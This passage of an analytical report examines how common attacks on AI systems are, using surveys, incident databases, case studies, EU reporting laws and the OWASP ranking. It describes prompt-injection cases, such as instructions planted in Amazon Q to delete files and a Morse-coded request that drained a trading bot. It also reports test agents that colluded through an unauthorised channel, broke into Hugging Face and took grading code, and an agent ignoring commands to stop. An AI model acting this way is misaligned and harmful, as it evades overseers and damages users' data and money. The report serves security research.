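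The classification could also be too strict. If all nine unclear replies were about real attacks on machine learning, the share would be 10%. Participants described only their worst experience, so someone who had suffered both a serious data breach and a minor evasion would appear in the table only under data breaches. Eight people each reported more than four circumventions but described only one. In a later answer about membership inference, another participant mentioned users who tried different comments to learn what set off a spam filter and then shared their findings, which sounds like preparation for evasion.

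If ordinary break-ins to the machines and accounts that run AI are included, the ten data breaches and other security problems might also count. The total would then be at most 15 of 139, or about 11%. The same 139 questionnaires therefore support figures of 2%, 4%, 11% or 17%, depending on what is counted.

Grosse and colleagues also tested how carefully people answered. Among the real attacks, they included an invented one in which altered training data would delete a model that had not yet been trained. Participants rated it much less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern about it. Poisoning was the most worrying of the real attacks, as it had been in 2020. However, it was always listed first, and the researchers suspected that participants had grown tired by the later questions.

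### Expectations for the next 12 months

On the same questionnaire, participants rated their risk of becoming the victim of an attack related to their AI in the next 12 months, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Of the 139, 17.2% chose high or very high and 49.6% low or very low. The remaining third chose the middle or did not answer. As a group, these practitioners did not expect widespread attacks on their own systems, though their views of the industry as a whole may have differed.

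These ratings are hard to turn into a checkable forecast. If "high" meant a 50% chance, the middle rating 20% and "low" 5%, the group expected about 18% of its members to suffer an attack within the year. If "high" meant 20%, the middle rating 5% and "low" 1%, it expected about 6%. Both readings fit the answers equally well, and the threefold difference between them is large enough to hide almost any trend. The question also came before the questionnaire had described any specific attack, so some participants were probably rating their risk of ordinary attacks such as password theft.

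In the survey, 17.2% rated a future risk as high, and 17.3% recalled at least one circumvention from any time in the past. These figures measure different things, and their similarity is a coincidence. Because the survey was anonymous and ran only once, nobody could check a year later whether the worried participants had been right.

Participants who rated their risk higher, or who had already experienced a circumvention, worked for organisations with more protective measures. People with knowledge of adversarial machine learning were more concerned about each real attack, but had not experienced significantly more circumventions. Surveys of security specialists are therefore likely to show more concern than surveys of the people who build the models, even where both groups have seen the same number of attacks.

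### What attackers can reach

The count may be low because most of the systems were hard to attack from outside. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a second survey, which asked 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 what outsiders could see and do. It compares their answers with the access that academic attacks assume.

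| Attack | What the attacker needs | Respondents whose systems allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion, knowing the model's inner workings | The model and its inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion without that knowledge | The inputs | 34.6% |
| Backdoor | The training data and the inputs | 4.7% |
| Model extraction | Queries and answers | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Queries and answers | 37.3% |

A quarter of respondents gave outsiders no access to anything. Many companies that let outsiders send queries set a low limit. About 16% of respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries over the whole life of the model, and a similar share allowed an unlimited number. Most published extraction attacks need between 100 and 100,000 queries. An attack that needs 1,000 queries could run against about 24% of the systems in the sample. That is a sizeable share, but well below what the research literature alone would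 lead someone to assume.

The gap was larger for poisoning. Most of the poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues considered assume that the attacker controls 10% to 30% of the training data, but only 6.6% of respondents made their training data accessible to outsiders. Supply-chain tampering remains possible, however, because 48% of respondents adapted models that someone else had trained. No organisation in the 2020 interviews had ranked supply-chain attacks first.

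The researchers suggest that limited access may help explain why earlier surveys found so few incidents. This explanation is plausible, but it applies to a kind of AI that no longer dominates. An assistant that reads incoming email, for example, accepts text from anyone who knows the address. The researchers did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and neither of their surveys asked about prompt injection. The low figures from 2022 and 2023 are therefore weak evidence about the systems that now cause the most concern.

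### What companies would notice

Respondents can report only the attacks that somebody noticed. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruiting them on the freelancing site Upwork without mentioning security. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning. Only one had put any defence in place, and none monitored their models for attacks.

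Some participants did watch for other problems by comparing recent data with older data, tracking accuracy or waiting for customers to complain. Mink and colleagues point out that such checks might reveal a poisoned model whose performance collapses, but only after the damage, and would probably miss an occasional adversarial example, an input crafted to fool the model. One participant, whose company let clients query its models over the internet, believed that adversarial examples would require a break-in to the company's own servers, a belief that would lead someone to look for the attack in the wrong place.

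Interview participants also explained why few companies defended themselves. Responsibility was unclear, so data scientists assumed the security team would handle attacks on models, but the two groups often had no contact. Deadlines left no time to learn about defences. A participant who worked for a defence contractor thought adequate protection would take three or four specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. Another, who built financial models, said a bank would not accept a defence that made predictions less accurate, because errors cost it money.

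The 21 freelancers studied by Mink and colleagues cannot represent the industry, and the researchers do not claim that they do, but larger studies suggest similar conclusions. In their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers spread widely around 50, with a quarter below about 25 and a quarter above about 75, and the researchers discarded the question because the answers were so uninformative. Practitioners apparently had no firm idea whether they would notice an attack. The share of attacks they recognise is therefore almost unknown, and the actual number of attacks could be much higher than the number reported in a survey.

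### Commercial surveys

Security companies publish much higher figures. The best known comes from HiddenLayer (2024), which sells products for protecting AI models. It surveyed 150 leaders in IT security and data science and announced that 77% of companies had "identified breaches to their AI in the past year". In the same month, *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) presented a database of 32 AI security incidents that combined published reports with newly collected ones. If HiddenLayer's figure was right, more than 110 companies had been breached among its 150 respondents alone.

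Other surveys from about the same time gave lower figures. HackerOne, which connects companies with hackers who test their security, found that a third of the US companies it polled had experienced an AI security incident in the previous year, according to Seals (2024). VentureBeat reported that the research firm Gartner found two in five organisations had suffered an AI privacy breach or security incident, and that a quarter of those incidents were malicious attacks.

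| Survey | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer, 2024 | "Breaches to their AI" in the past year | 77% |
| Gartner, reported by VentureBeat | AI privacy breaches or security incidents | About 40% |
| HackerOne, reported by Seals | AI security incidents in the last year | About 33% |
| Grosse and colleagues | Any circumvention, at any time | 17.3% |
| Gartner, malicious only | Estimate from the two Gartner figures | About 10% |
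| Grosse and colleagues, after reading the descriptions | Attacks on machine learning, at any time | 3.6% |

**The wording of the question** accounts for a large part of the range. Gartner's figure falls from 40% of organisations to about 10% when accidents and other non-malicious events are excluded, because a quarter of the incidents were malicious. Elsewhere in the same article, VentureBeat gives the figures as 41% and 27%, which makes 11%. The calculation assumes that malicious incidents were spread across organisations in the same way as other incidents. If 40 out of 100 organisations had four incidents each, and one of each organisation's four was malicious, then all 40 were attacked, although only a quarter of the incidents were malicious. If a few organisations had most of the malicious incidents, the true share would be well below 10%.

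Closer examination also ruled out most of the positive answers in the academic survey, leaving five of 24. But the two surveys filtered for different things. Gartner separated malicious events from the rest, and 60% of its incidents were data compromises by insiders. Grosse and colleagues removed ordinary security problems but kept two cases that may have been accidents. HiddenLayer's announcement contains no such breakdown. It also lists deepfakes and AI-written phishing among the risks, so respondents could reasonably have counted attacks that use AI as well as attacks on it.

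Some newer surveys use even wider categories. *Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach* (2026) describes a survey by FusionAuth, a company that sells login software. It found that 65% of respondents had a confirmed "AI identity-related security incident" in the past 12 months and another 23% had a near miss, for a total of 88%. A survey by the network-monitoring company ExtraHop combined such categories, and 85% of its more than 1,800 respondents had experienced security incidents, data exposures or near misses, according to *Internal AI systems emerge as top breach risk* (Mitchell, 2026). A figure this broad will be high in any year, so it has little room to rise if attacks increase.

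The choice of respondents matters as much. HiddenLayer's respondents answered for their whole companies, which had an average of 1,689 AI models in production. The participants in the academic survey were mainly engineers, researchers and data scientists, many of whom would have known only about their own projects. If each of 1,689 models had an independent chance of about one in 1,150 of being breached in a year, the company would have a 77% chance of at least one breach. A company with five models and the same risk per model would have a 0.4% chance. Real breaches are not independent, since one stolen password could give access to hundreds of models, but most large companies can still have a breach in a year when hardly any AI systems are breached.

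Respondents also differ in how well they detect attacks. FusionAuth called it a paradox that the organisations most confident in their security reported the most incidents. They may have become overconfident, but they may also have had better monitoring and so found more of the incidents that occurred. In HiddenLayer's survey, only 14% of respondents said their companies were planning and testing for attacks on AI models, yet 77% had identified a breach. Either companies find such breaches easily without preparing for them, or many of the breaches were of a kind that ordinary security tools detect.

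The most obvious reason to doubt these surveys is that the companies publishing them have a commercial interest in the results. HiddenLayer's announcement moves from the 77% to a description of its products, and FusionAuth reported a crisis in the area where it does business. Such companies choose the question and the headline, and they have little reason to publish a survey that finds no problem. But HackerOne also sells security, and its figure was less than half of HiddenLayer's, so commercial interest cannot explain the whole difference. Respondents have interests too. In HiddenLayer's next survey, 45% of organisations admitted choosing not to report an AI-related breach for fear of harming their reputation. People who hide a breach from the public may also hide it from a pollster, which would make the figures too low.

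Figures also change as others repeat them. VentureBeat wrote that nearly 30% of organisations using AI had experienced data poisoning, citing a 2023 Gartner report. That is hard to reconcile with the estimate that only about 10% had suffered any malicious attack. The same article includes a Gartner prediction that 30% of attacks on AI would use poisoning, model theft or adversarial samples, so the writer may have turned a forecast about the types of attack into a finding about how common they are.

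### Surveys repeated over time

Even a biased survey could show growth if the same kind of people answered the same question every year. HiddenLayer has come closest to this, with three annual surveys.

| HiddenLayer survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 150 | 77% identified breaches in the past year |
| 2025 | 250 | 74% "definitely" had a breach in 2024, "up from 67%" |
| 2026 | 250 | 31% did not know whether they had a breach |

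HiddenLayer's second survey (2025) reported that the share of respondents with breaches rose from 67% to 74%, although the previous year's headline figure was 77%. The 77% most likely combined respondents who were certain of a breach with others who thought one probable. VentureBeat wrote that the remaining 23% were uncertain, which would mean that none of the 150 respondents was confident of having avoided a breach. Whether 74% is compared with 67% or 77%, the change is too small to show a trend. Even if both samples had been random, the 95% interval for the rise from 67% to 74% would run from a fall of about two percentage points to a rise of about 16.

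The announcement of the third survey, by HiddenLayer (2026), gives no overall breach rate. Since 31% of respondents did not know whether they had had a breach, at most 69% can have reported one, which is lower than the headline rate in either earlier survey. Breaches may have become rarer, respondents may have become more willing to admit they did not know, or the sample may have differed. The company's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* web page refers to more than 500 security professionals, twice the number in the announcement.

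The reported trend in concern about "shadow AI", meaning AI that staff use without approval, is also doubtful. According to the 2026 announcement, 76% of organisations see it as a definite or probable problem, up from 61% in 2025. But the 61% figure appears in the 2024 announcement, while the 2025 announcement gives 72% and describes shadow AI as a major risk. The rise was 15 points in one year, 15 points in two years or four points in one year, depending on which earlier figure is the right comparison.

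The surveys are more informative about the kinds of breach. Malware in models from public repositories was the most cited source in both 2025 (45%) and 2026 (35%), and agents accounted for about one in eight reported breaches in 2026. This malware is ordinary malicious software inside a model file, and its prominence fits the 2023 finding that nearly half of practitioners build on other people's models. A scanner can detect it, and HiddenLayer sells one. A company whose scanner catches an infected file before anyone opens it might well answer that it had identified a breach.

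Darktrace's *The Threat Landscape* has a cleaner series. In three consecutive years, the security company asked respondents whether they agreed that they were not adequately prepared for AI-powered threats, and 60% agreed in 2024, 45% in 2025 and 46% in 2026. The wording stayed the same, so the fall between 2024 and 2025 may well be real. But the question concerns attackers who use AI, not attacks on AI systems, and it measures confidence, which can improve while attacks increase. The annual AI survey of the SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation, is in its second year and had 536 respondents. It covers how security teams adopt and govern AI and how they view its offensive use, so it is not about attacks on deployed AI systems either.

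Grosse and colleagues had the best opportunity to measure a trend. Their 2023 survey repeated the earlier question about circumventions almost word for word and asked again about the next 12 months, though on a scale of 1 to 100 instead of the original five points. The resulting paper reports no answers to either question. Even with the answers, a trend would have been hard to measure because the question about circumventions had no time limit. Suppose that 2% of practitioners experience their first attack each year. Among people who started work in the same year, 2% will have experienced an attack after one year, 4% after two and nearly 10% after five. A survey that asks whether they have ever experienced one would show steady growth even though the rate of attacks had not changed.

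## Documented attacks and incident databases

Readers can usually check the entries in an incident database because each refers to a publicly described event, whereas a survey answer relies on one person's memory. Several organisations keep these databases, and the best-known ones grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, but few of the new entries describe attacks on AI systems.

### How an event becomes a record

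Suppose a customer persuades a shop's chatbot to issue refunds it should have denied. An accountant notices the missing money, and an engineer finds the cause if the shop has kept the conversations. For outsiders to learn of the attack, the shop then has to tell somebody or the customer has to boast about it. If a journalist writes a story, the editors of an incident database may find it, check it against their rules, number it and categorize it.

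Those rules vary. An editor who collects harms from AI would accept the refund story, but one who collects software flaws might not, because the chatbot's code ran as written and the shop had given it the power to pay refunds.

| Collection | Who enters records | What qualifies | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | MITRE, a US non-profit, partly from submissions | Attacks on AI, including researchers' exercises | 57 in August 2026 |
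| AI Incident Database | Editors, from news and public submissions | Harm or near-harm from AI in use, with or without an attacker | Numbered up to 1828 in November 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Software that reads the news | Incidents and "hazards", which include warnings | About 19,565 in December 2026 |
| CVE list | Software makers and other authorised bodies | Publicly disclosed software flaws, exploited or not | More than 40,000 new flaws a year |
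| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Flaws on the CVE list that attackers have used | Roughly 200 new flaws a year |

The AI Vulnerability Database, kept by the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, also takes submissions from the public. It groups weaknesses in models into security, ethics and performance, so a biased answer can appear alongside a jailbreak. Its entries describe what can go wrong with a model, and the number of entries depends mainly on how much testing people do.

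### Growth in the collections

MITRE's ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI, modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for ordinary computer networks. Its case studies show the techniques in use. ATLAS launched with 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021), and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives a total of 33 for September 2025. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 42 for November 2025, and the training company EC-Council put the total at 57 by August 2026. By these counts, ATLAS gained 20 case studies in its first four years and 24 in the next 11 months.

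Attackers may have become more active, but work on documenting attacks also increased. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project in which 16 organisations, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike, helped expand the ATLAS catalogue. The project made it easier for outsiders to submit cases, moved ATLAS to monthly releases and produced more than 20 new case studies. These additions could account for most of the increase in case studies.

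EC-Council calls MITRE's case studies "real-world", but they include exercises in which researchers attacked a system to test it. Since autumn 2025, MITRE has also graded each technique by the evidence behind it. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a test on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has been used in a real attack. The grades clearly separate research from crime, but they can't measure growth, because a single real attack makes a technique "realized" and later attacks don't change its grade.

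The AI Incident Database has a longer series. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reported incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October. Editors number new incidents, so later changes in the count can be tracked using the numbers in Atherton's (2025) quarterly summaries, in *AI Incident Roundup*, and on the database's home page in mid-November 2026.

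| Period | New incident numbers | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 210 | 60 |

The monthly rate rose by nearly 80% in about a year. But Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 entries from May to July by theme and put only 11 under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Those 11 include at least three attacks on AI systems, three attacks that used AI against other targets and three failures with no attacker, such as an agent that tried to delete its user's emails despite commands to stop. The largest theme was scams and impersonation, with 27 entries.

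If about three entries a quarter concern attacks on AI, that is too few to show a trend. Even if the underlying rate stayed at exactly three, chance alone would produce six or more entries in about one of every 12 quarters, and a chart would appear to show that attacks had doubled.

The two collections also overlap less than one might expect. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) identifies at least nine security cases in the AI Incident Database that are missing from ATLAS, including six that it classes as traditional attacks rather than adversarial ones.

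The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs by far the largest collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It held about 19,565 entries in early December 2026, up from about 18,935 around 10 November, which is about 27 new entries a day. Software gathers the news stories, and an AI model writes the summaries and labels each event. Of the 18 newest entries in early December, seven were warnings, including one from Elon Musk about human extinction and one from Denmark's central bank about cyber risks. Three described attacks that used AI against governments or an internet provider, and none described an attack on an AI system. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so the growth in the total partly reflects how much journalists write about AI.

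### Flaws and their exploitation

Security researchers look for flaws so that companies can fix them before criminals find them. In ten days of July 2026, four research teams published ways to break AI agents (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). One team, from the firm Manifold Security, showed that any browser extension could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read its user's email and documents. A cluster like this shows that researchers are busy and that agents have serious weaknesses, but not that anyone has been harmed. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, hardly any of the flaws that researchers reported to companies had led to real harm.

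For ordinary software, separate lists record disclosed flaws and flaws that attackers have used. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly disclosed flaw a number. CISA adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog only if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and users have a clear remedy, such as installing an update. Only about one in 200 new flaws ends up in KEV, so the growth of the CVE list is a poor guide to the amount of crime.

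AI systems now appear on KEV too. In May 2026, CISA added a flaw rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents and workflows, according to GajShield's *CISA Adds Exploited Langflow and Trend Micro Apex One Vulnerabilities to KEV*. CISA added another Langflow flaw in July, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026). ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that CISA added a third in August, which let attackers without an account run their own code.

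These entries are good evidence that attackers break into systems that run AI, but poor evidence about attacks on models, because the May and August flaws were ordinary programming errors that could occur in any web application. GajShield sensibly points out that attackers don't care whether a vulnerable system is an AI experiment, as long as it holds passwords and connects to something useful.

Musser and colleagues explain why weaknesses in models fit these lists badly. A model's weaknesses come from its training data and method, so fixing one may require expensive retraining or be impossible. A weakness can also disappear when the developer updates the model, or affect only one customer's version. No update removes a model's general susceptibility to prompt injection, so this weakness could fail CISA's requirement for a clear remedy even if criminals exploited it every day. KEV is therefore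 likely to keep covering break-ins to AI software but not most attacks on the models inside.

### What individual cases show

One ATLAS case study concerns a man who got past ID.me's identity checks, filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021, and received at least $3.4 million. He used forged driving licences with stolen names and photographs of himself in wigs, then wore the matching wig for the company's selfie check. The face-recognition model correctly matched two pictures of the same man. The mistake was accepting the forged licence, so this is an attack on an AI system only if "AI system" means the whole identity service, not just the model. Case studies can also leave out many attempts. This one covers a single man's claims, although ID.me detected tens of thousands of attempts in late 2020 alone.

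EchoLeak, a flaw found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, received a CVE number and a severity score of 9.3, higher than many flaws that criminals use. Microsoft said that it had affected no customers, but outsiders can't check this because only Microsoft could search the relevant logs. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The CVE number also reflects a policy change, since Microsoft began issuing them for critical flaws in its cloud services only in 2024. A chart of AI flaws with CVE numbers would therefore have risen after that date even if the products had stayed equally safe.

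In July 2025, someone inserted instructions into an official release of Amazon Q, a coding assistant that developers had installed more than 900,000 times. The instructions told the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said that an error in the inserted code had stopped it from running and that no customer had lost anything. The person responsible told the news site 404 Media that they had deliberately made the code defective to expose Amazon's poor security. Had the code worked, the attack could have been among the most damaging on record. The case could be classified as supply-chain tampering, prompt injection or a protest, and counted as one attempt or hundreds of thousands.

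By 2026, attackers were getting money and accounts out of AI agents. On 4 May, according to the incident list in Atherton, a user of the social network X reportedly used a request hidden in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. At the end of the month, people reportedly used Meta's AI support bot to take over high-profile Instagram accounts. In both cases, the bot could already do what the attacker wanted, and the attacker only had to get it to act. These are the best examples so far of the growth that the economic argument predicts, because attackers could profit directly from what the agents were able to do. In a third case from May, where the reward was less obvious, a petition to a Brazilian labour court reportedly contained a hidden instruction meant to influence an AI system called Galileu.

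### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It seems those 700 were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

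The event fits poorly into almost every category. If each step is classified by its target, as with attacks that combine several methods, the intrusion is an ordinary break-in to servers that hold AI models, and it belongs with stolen weights and hijacked accounts rather than prompt injection. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers and retrieved private grading code, which makes the system for testing AI the target of that step.

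Intent is harder to settle. The agents planned what they did, but nobody at OpenAI wanted them to do it. Hugging Face experienced an intrusion like any other, while on OpenAI's side it was an accident, or negligence, which is roughly what California alleged when it sued the company in November. An editor who requires a human attacker would leave the event out of a count of attacks, one who looks only at what happened to the victim would include it, and one who counts attackers could record 700.

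The main collections' rules don't help much in classifying the break-in. The AI Incident Database covers harm from AI regardless of who intended it, so both the break-in and robotaxi crashes qualify. KEV would include the break-in only as evidence that someone had exploited a particular software flaw. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that tracks cyberattacks in which attackers used AI, had 80 entries for 2025 and 177 for 2026 by mid-November. An attack by unsupervised agents involves similar methods to those entries, but no person chose the victim.

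When measuring growth, it makes most sense to record the break-in as an attack on AI infrastructure but leave it out of the trend for attacks by people. The agents had no use for money and paid nothing for their attempts, so the incentives that might drive criminals to use AI do not explain what they did. The number of such events depends on how many agents companies test and how well they contain them.

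Other escapes were not attacks on AI systems. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, during a July evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. In late October, agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, an AI research organisation.

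These events also show how disclosure can create a surge in recorded incidents, since one company's decision to look back and publish added ten to the public record in about a month. In September, OpenAI introduced a voluntary framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour by its models that goes against what the company intends, and revealed six more incidents at the same time (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). A month later it disclosed another four, including two that it rated critical but had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

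### Why the counts mislead

The number of incidents a database records depends partly on what its editors search for. Reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo led Atherton to search local coverage and work backwards, which produced 15 of the 148 new entries from May to July 2026. The database's cybersecurity group contains three clear attacks on AI. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. Newspapers' choices have the same effect on a larger scale, since they are more likely to cover a strange attack on a famous chatbot than a stolen password at a small firm. Only 57 of the 289 entries in *AI Hacking Incidents* draw on two or more independent publishers.

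Incident databases also add events years after they happen. In 2026, for example, the AI Incident Database added a wrongful arrest from 2021. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the totals for past years continue to change. Charting incidents by date of entry avoids the false dip in recent months but mixes incidents from several years.

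Companies can hide some attacks more easily than others. Celebrities notice and complain when attackers take over their Instagram accounts, but when a rival copies a model, only the company that owns it is in a position to report the attack, and it may prefer to say nothing.

Some attacks go unrecorded because nobody kept the evidence. In an indirect prompt injection, the evidence is the text that the agent read. If the agent's owner did not save a copy and the attacker has since removed the text from the web page, an investigator sees only the agent's strange behavior, such as an unexpected payment. A database editor would probably file that as an ordinary mistake. Better logging would let editors identify some of these cases as attacks.

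Pranks are hard to classify. Atherton's list of entries for the winter of 2025–26 includes a viral one at Taco Bell, where an order for 18,000 cups of water disrupted an AI drive-through. It meets the definition of an attack, but few security managers would want to count it together with a theft.

Editors also tend to classify an event by its consequence. The entries from May 2026 include a fraud in the Indian city of Ahmedabad, in which criminals reportedly used deepfakes to change the mobile number linked to a businessman's record in Aadhaar, India's national identity system. Atherton placed it with scams and impersonation, which is reasonable for readers interested in fraud. But if the deepfakes got past an automated face check, it was also an evasion attack, and a search of only the cybersecurity group would miss it. The three clear attacks in that group are therefore a minimum count.

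None of the collections records how many systems were exposed, so the three Langflow flaws added to KEV within about three months do not show whether the risk to each installation rose. Popular software attracts both more research and more attacks, and either can increase its share of the record.

### What reporting laws could add

A legal duty to report would reduce the dependence on journalists and volunteers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital components, has imposed one since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers have 24 hours to warn their national response team of a flaw that attackers are exploiting, and 72 hours to send a fuller notice (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems*). They must also report severe incidents that affect the security of their products. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

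However, the Act governs products, and many attacks on AI agents exploit how a customer has set them up. If a company connects a sound product to its bank account and a stranger talks the agent into paying, there may be no product flaw to report. Services that run entirely online fall largely outside the Act, as do failed attempts.

The EU's AI Act instead bases reporting on harm. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, must report serious incidents: deaths and serious injuries, major disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. The usual deadline is 15 days, but it is shorter for the most serious cases. In July 2026, the EU postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so this part of the law will probably yield little data before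 then. Reported incidents also need not involve an attacker, so someone would still have to separate attacks from accidents.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. Several of them signed a voluntary code that gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights. According to *EU's first AI Act case marks a threshold for AI agents* (Linford, 2026), the EU's AI Office sent its first enforcement requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, over breaches by their agents.

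Applying the two laws to the cases above gives a rough idea of what they would cover, assuming both had been fully in force and the products were on sale in the EU.

| Case | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited Langflow flaws | Yes | Only if serious harm followed in a high-risk use |
| Tampering with Amazon Q | Yes, as a severe incident | No |
| EchoLeak | No, without known exploitation | No |
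| Grok-linked trading bot | Probably not | Probably not |
| Instagram takeovers through Meta's bot | Probably not | Probably not |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Only if it exploited a flaw in a product | Probably, through the duty on model developers |

Both laws would probably miss the two thefts from working agents, which are the cases most relevant to the forecast growth. They would usually miss quiet model extraction too, because it needs no software flaw and injures nobody.

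Companies send these reports to authorities, so the reports will be useful as public evidence only if the authorities publish totals. Any series will also begin with an artificial jump, because the Cyber Resilience Act did not require companies to report exploited flaws before September 2026. The first fair comparison, between two full years under the same rules, will be possible in September 2028.

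## How practitioners rank attack types, and how the ranking compares with incidents

Until mandatory reports accumulate, security teams must rely largely on expert opinion to decide which attacks to prepare for. The best-known ranking comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose lists of software weaknesses many companies use as checklists. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications covers products built on large language models (LLMs). The third edition, published in August 2026, is the first to combine a vote of practitioners with a count of incidents, which allows a rare comparison between experts' concerns and publicly recorded incidents.

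### The vote, the incidents and the list

In its announcement, OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of AI security experts but does not say exactly how many there were or how it chose them. The wider project has more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn, including developers, researchers, government staff and security vendors. Steve Wilson, who founded the list and co-led the new edition, is an executive at the security company Exabeam, and Constantin advises readers to keep that in mind. Voters judged which risks matter most, so they could reasonably rank a rare but disastrous attack above a common but minor one.

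Wilson described the incident data to the security company ReversingLabs. His team collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, then built classifiers, which are programs that sorted the records by type of risk. Of these records, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to sort. The other 1,075 may not resemble the rest, because when a record has little detail, often nobody worked out the cause of the incident.

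"Incident" is also too strong a word for much of this material, since vulnerability databases list flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. A separate public dataset, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, covers real attacks, disclosed flaws, researchers' demonstrations and the findings of hired testers, and it has an entry for each type of probe in a popular testing tool. It held 7,725 entries in June 2026, almost the same number as OWASP's collection, though nothing published connects the two. If OWASP's collection has a similar mix, its count partly measures what researchers chose to study.

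The final ranking gave the vote a weight of three-quarters and the incidents one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders chose these weights because they thought one noisy year of data should not override the judgement of so many practitioners. The list below shows the final ranking and each entry's place in the previous edition.

| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
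| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input makes the model act in ways its developer did not intend |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | The system reveals personal data, trade secrets or passwords |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A model, dataset or software component from outside is unsafe |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Tampered data or weights change the model's behaviour |
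| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Unlimited use runs up bills, stops the service or lets someone copy the model |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | People or software act on a convincing wrong answer |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Instructions and other text meant only for the model come out |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Faults in the search system that supplies documents to the model expose or corrupt them |
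| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Other software uses the model's output without checking it |

Eight of the ten entries moved, but none of the moves shows that a type of attack became more or less common. The moves are hard to interpret because OWASP changed the method and several definitions at the same time. Improper output handling fell five places even though its definition became wider. Hidden context exposure replaced a narrower entry about leaked system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Unbounded consumption rose four places because practitioners gave it more weight, according to Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*.

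The rise of excessive agency has better support. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for AI agents, says the vote and the incidents agree most clearly on this risk. The Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術 notes in its column *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026) that OWASP added little to the entry's text, and concludes that long-standing worries have begun to come true as agents spread. That is a reasonable reading, although more agents would produce more such failures even if each agent were as safe as before.

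### What a quarter of the weight can do

The simplest way to combine the vote and the incidents would be a weighted average of each entry's two ranks, but this does not seem to be what OWASP did. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the ten altogether. If it was first in the vote and twelfth in the incidents, its score would be

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75

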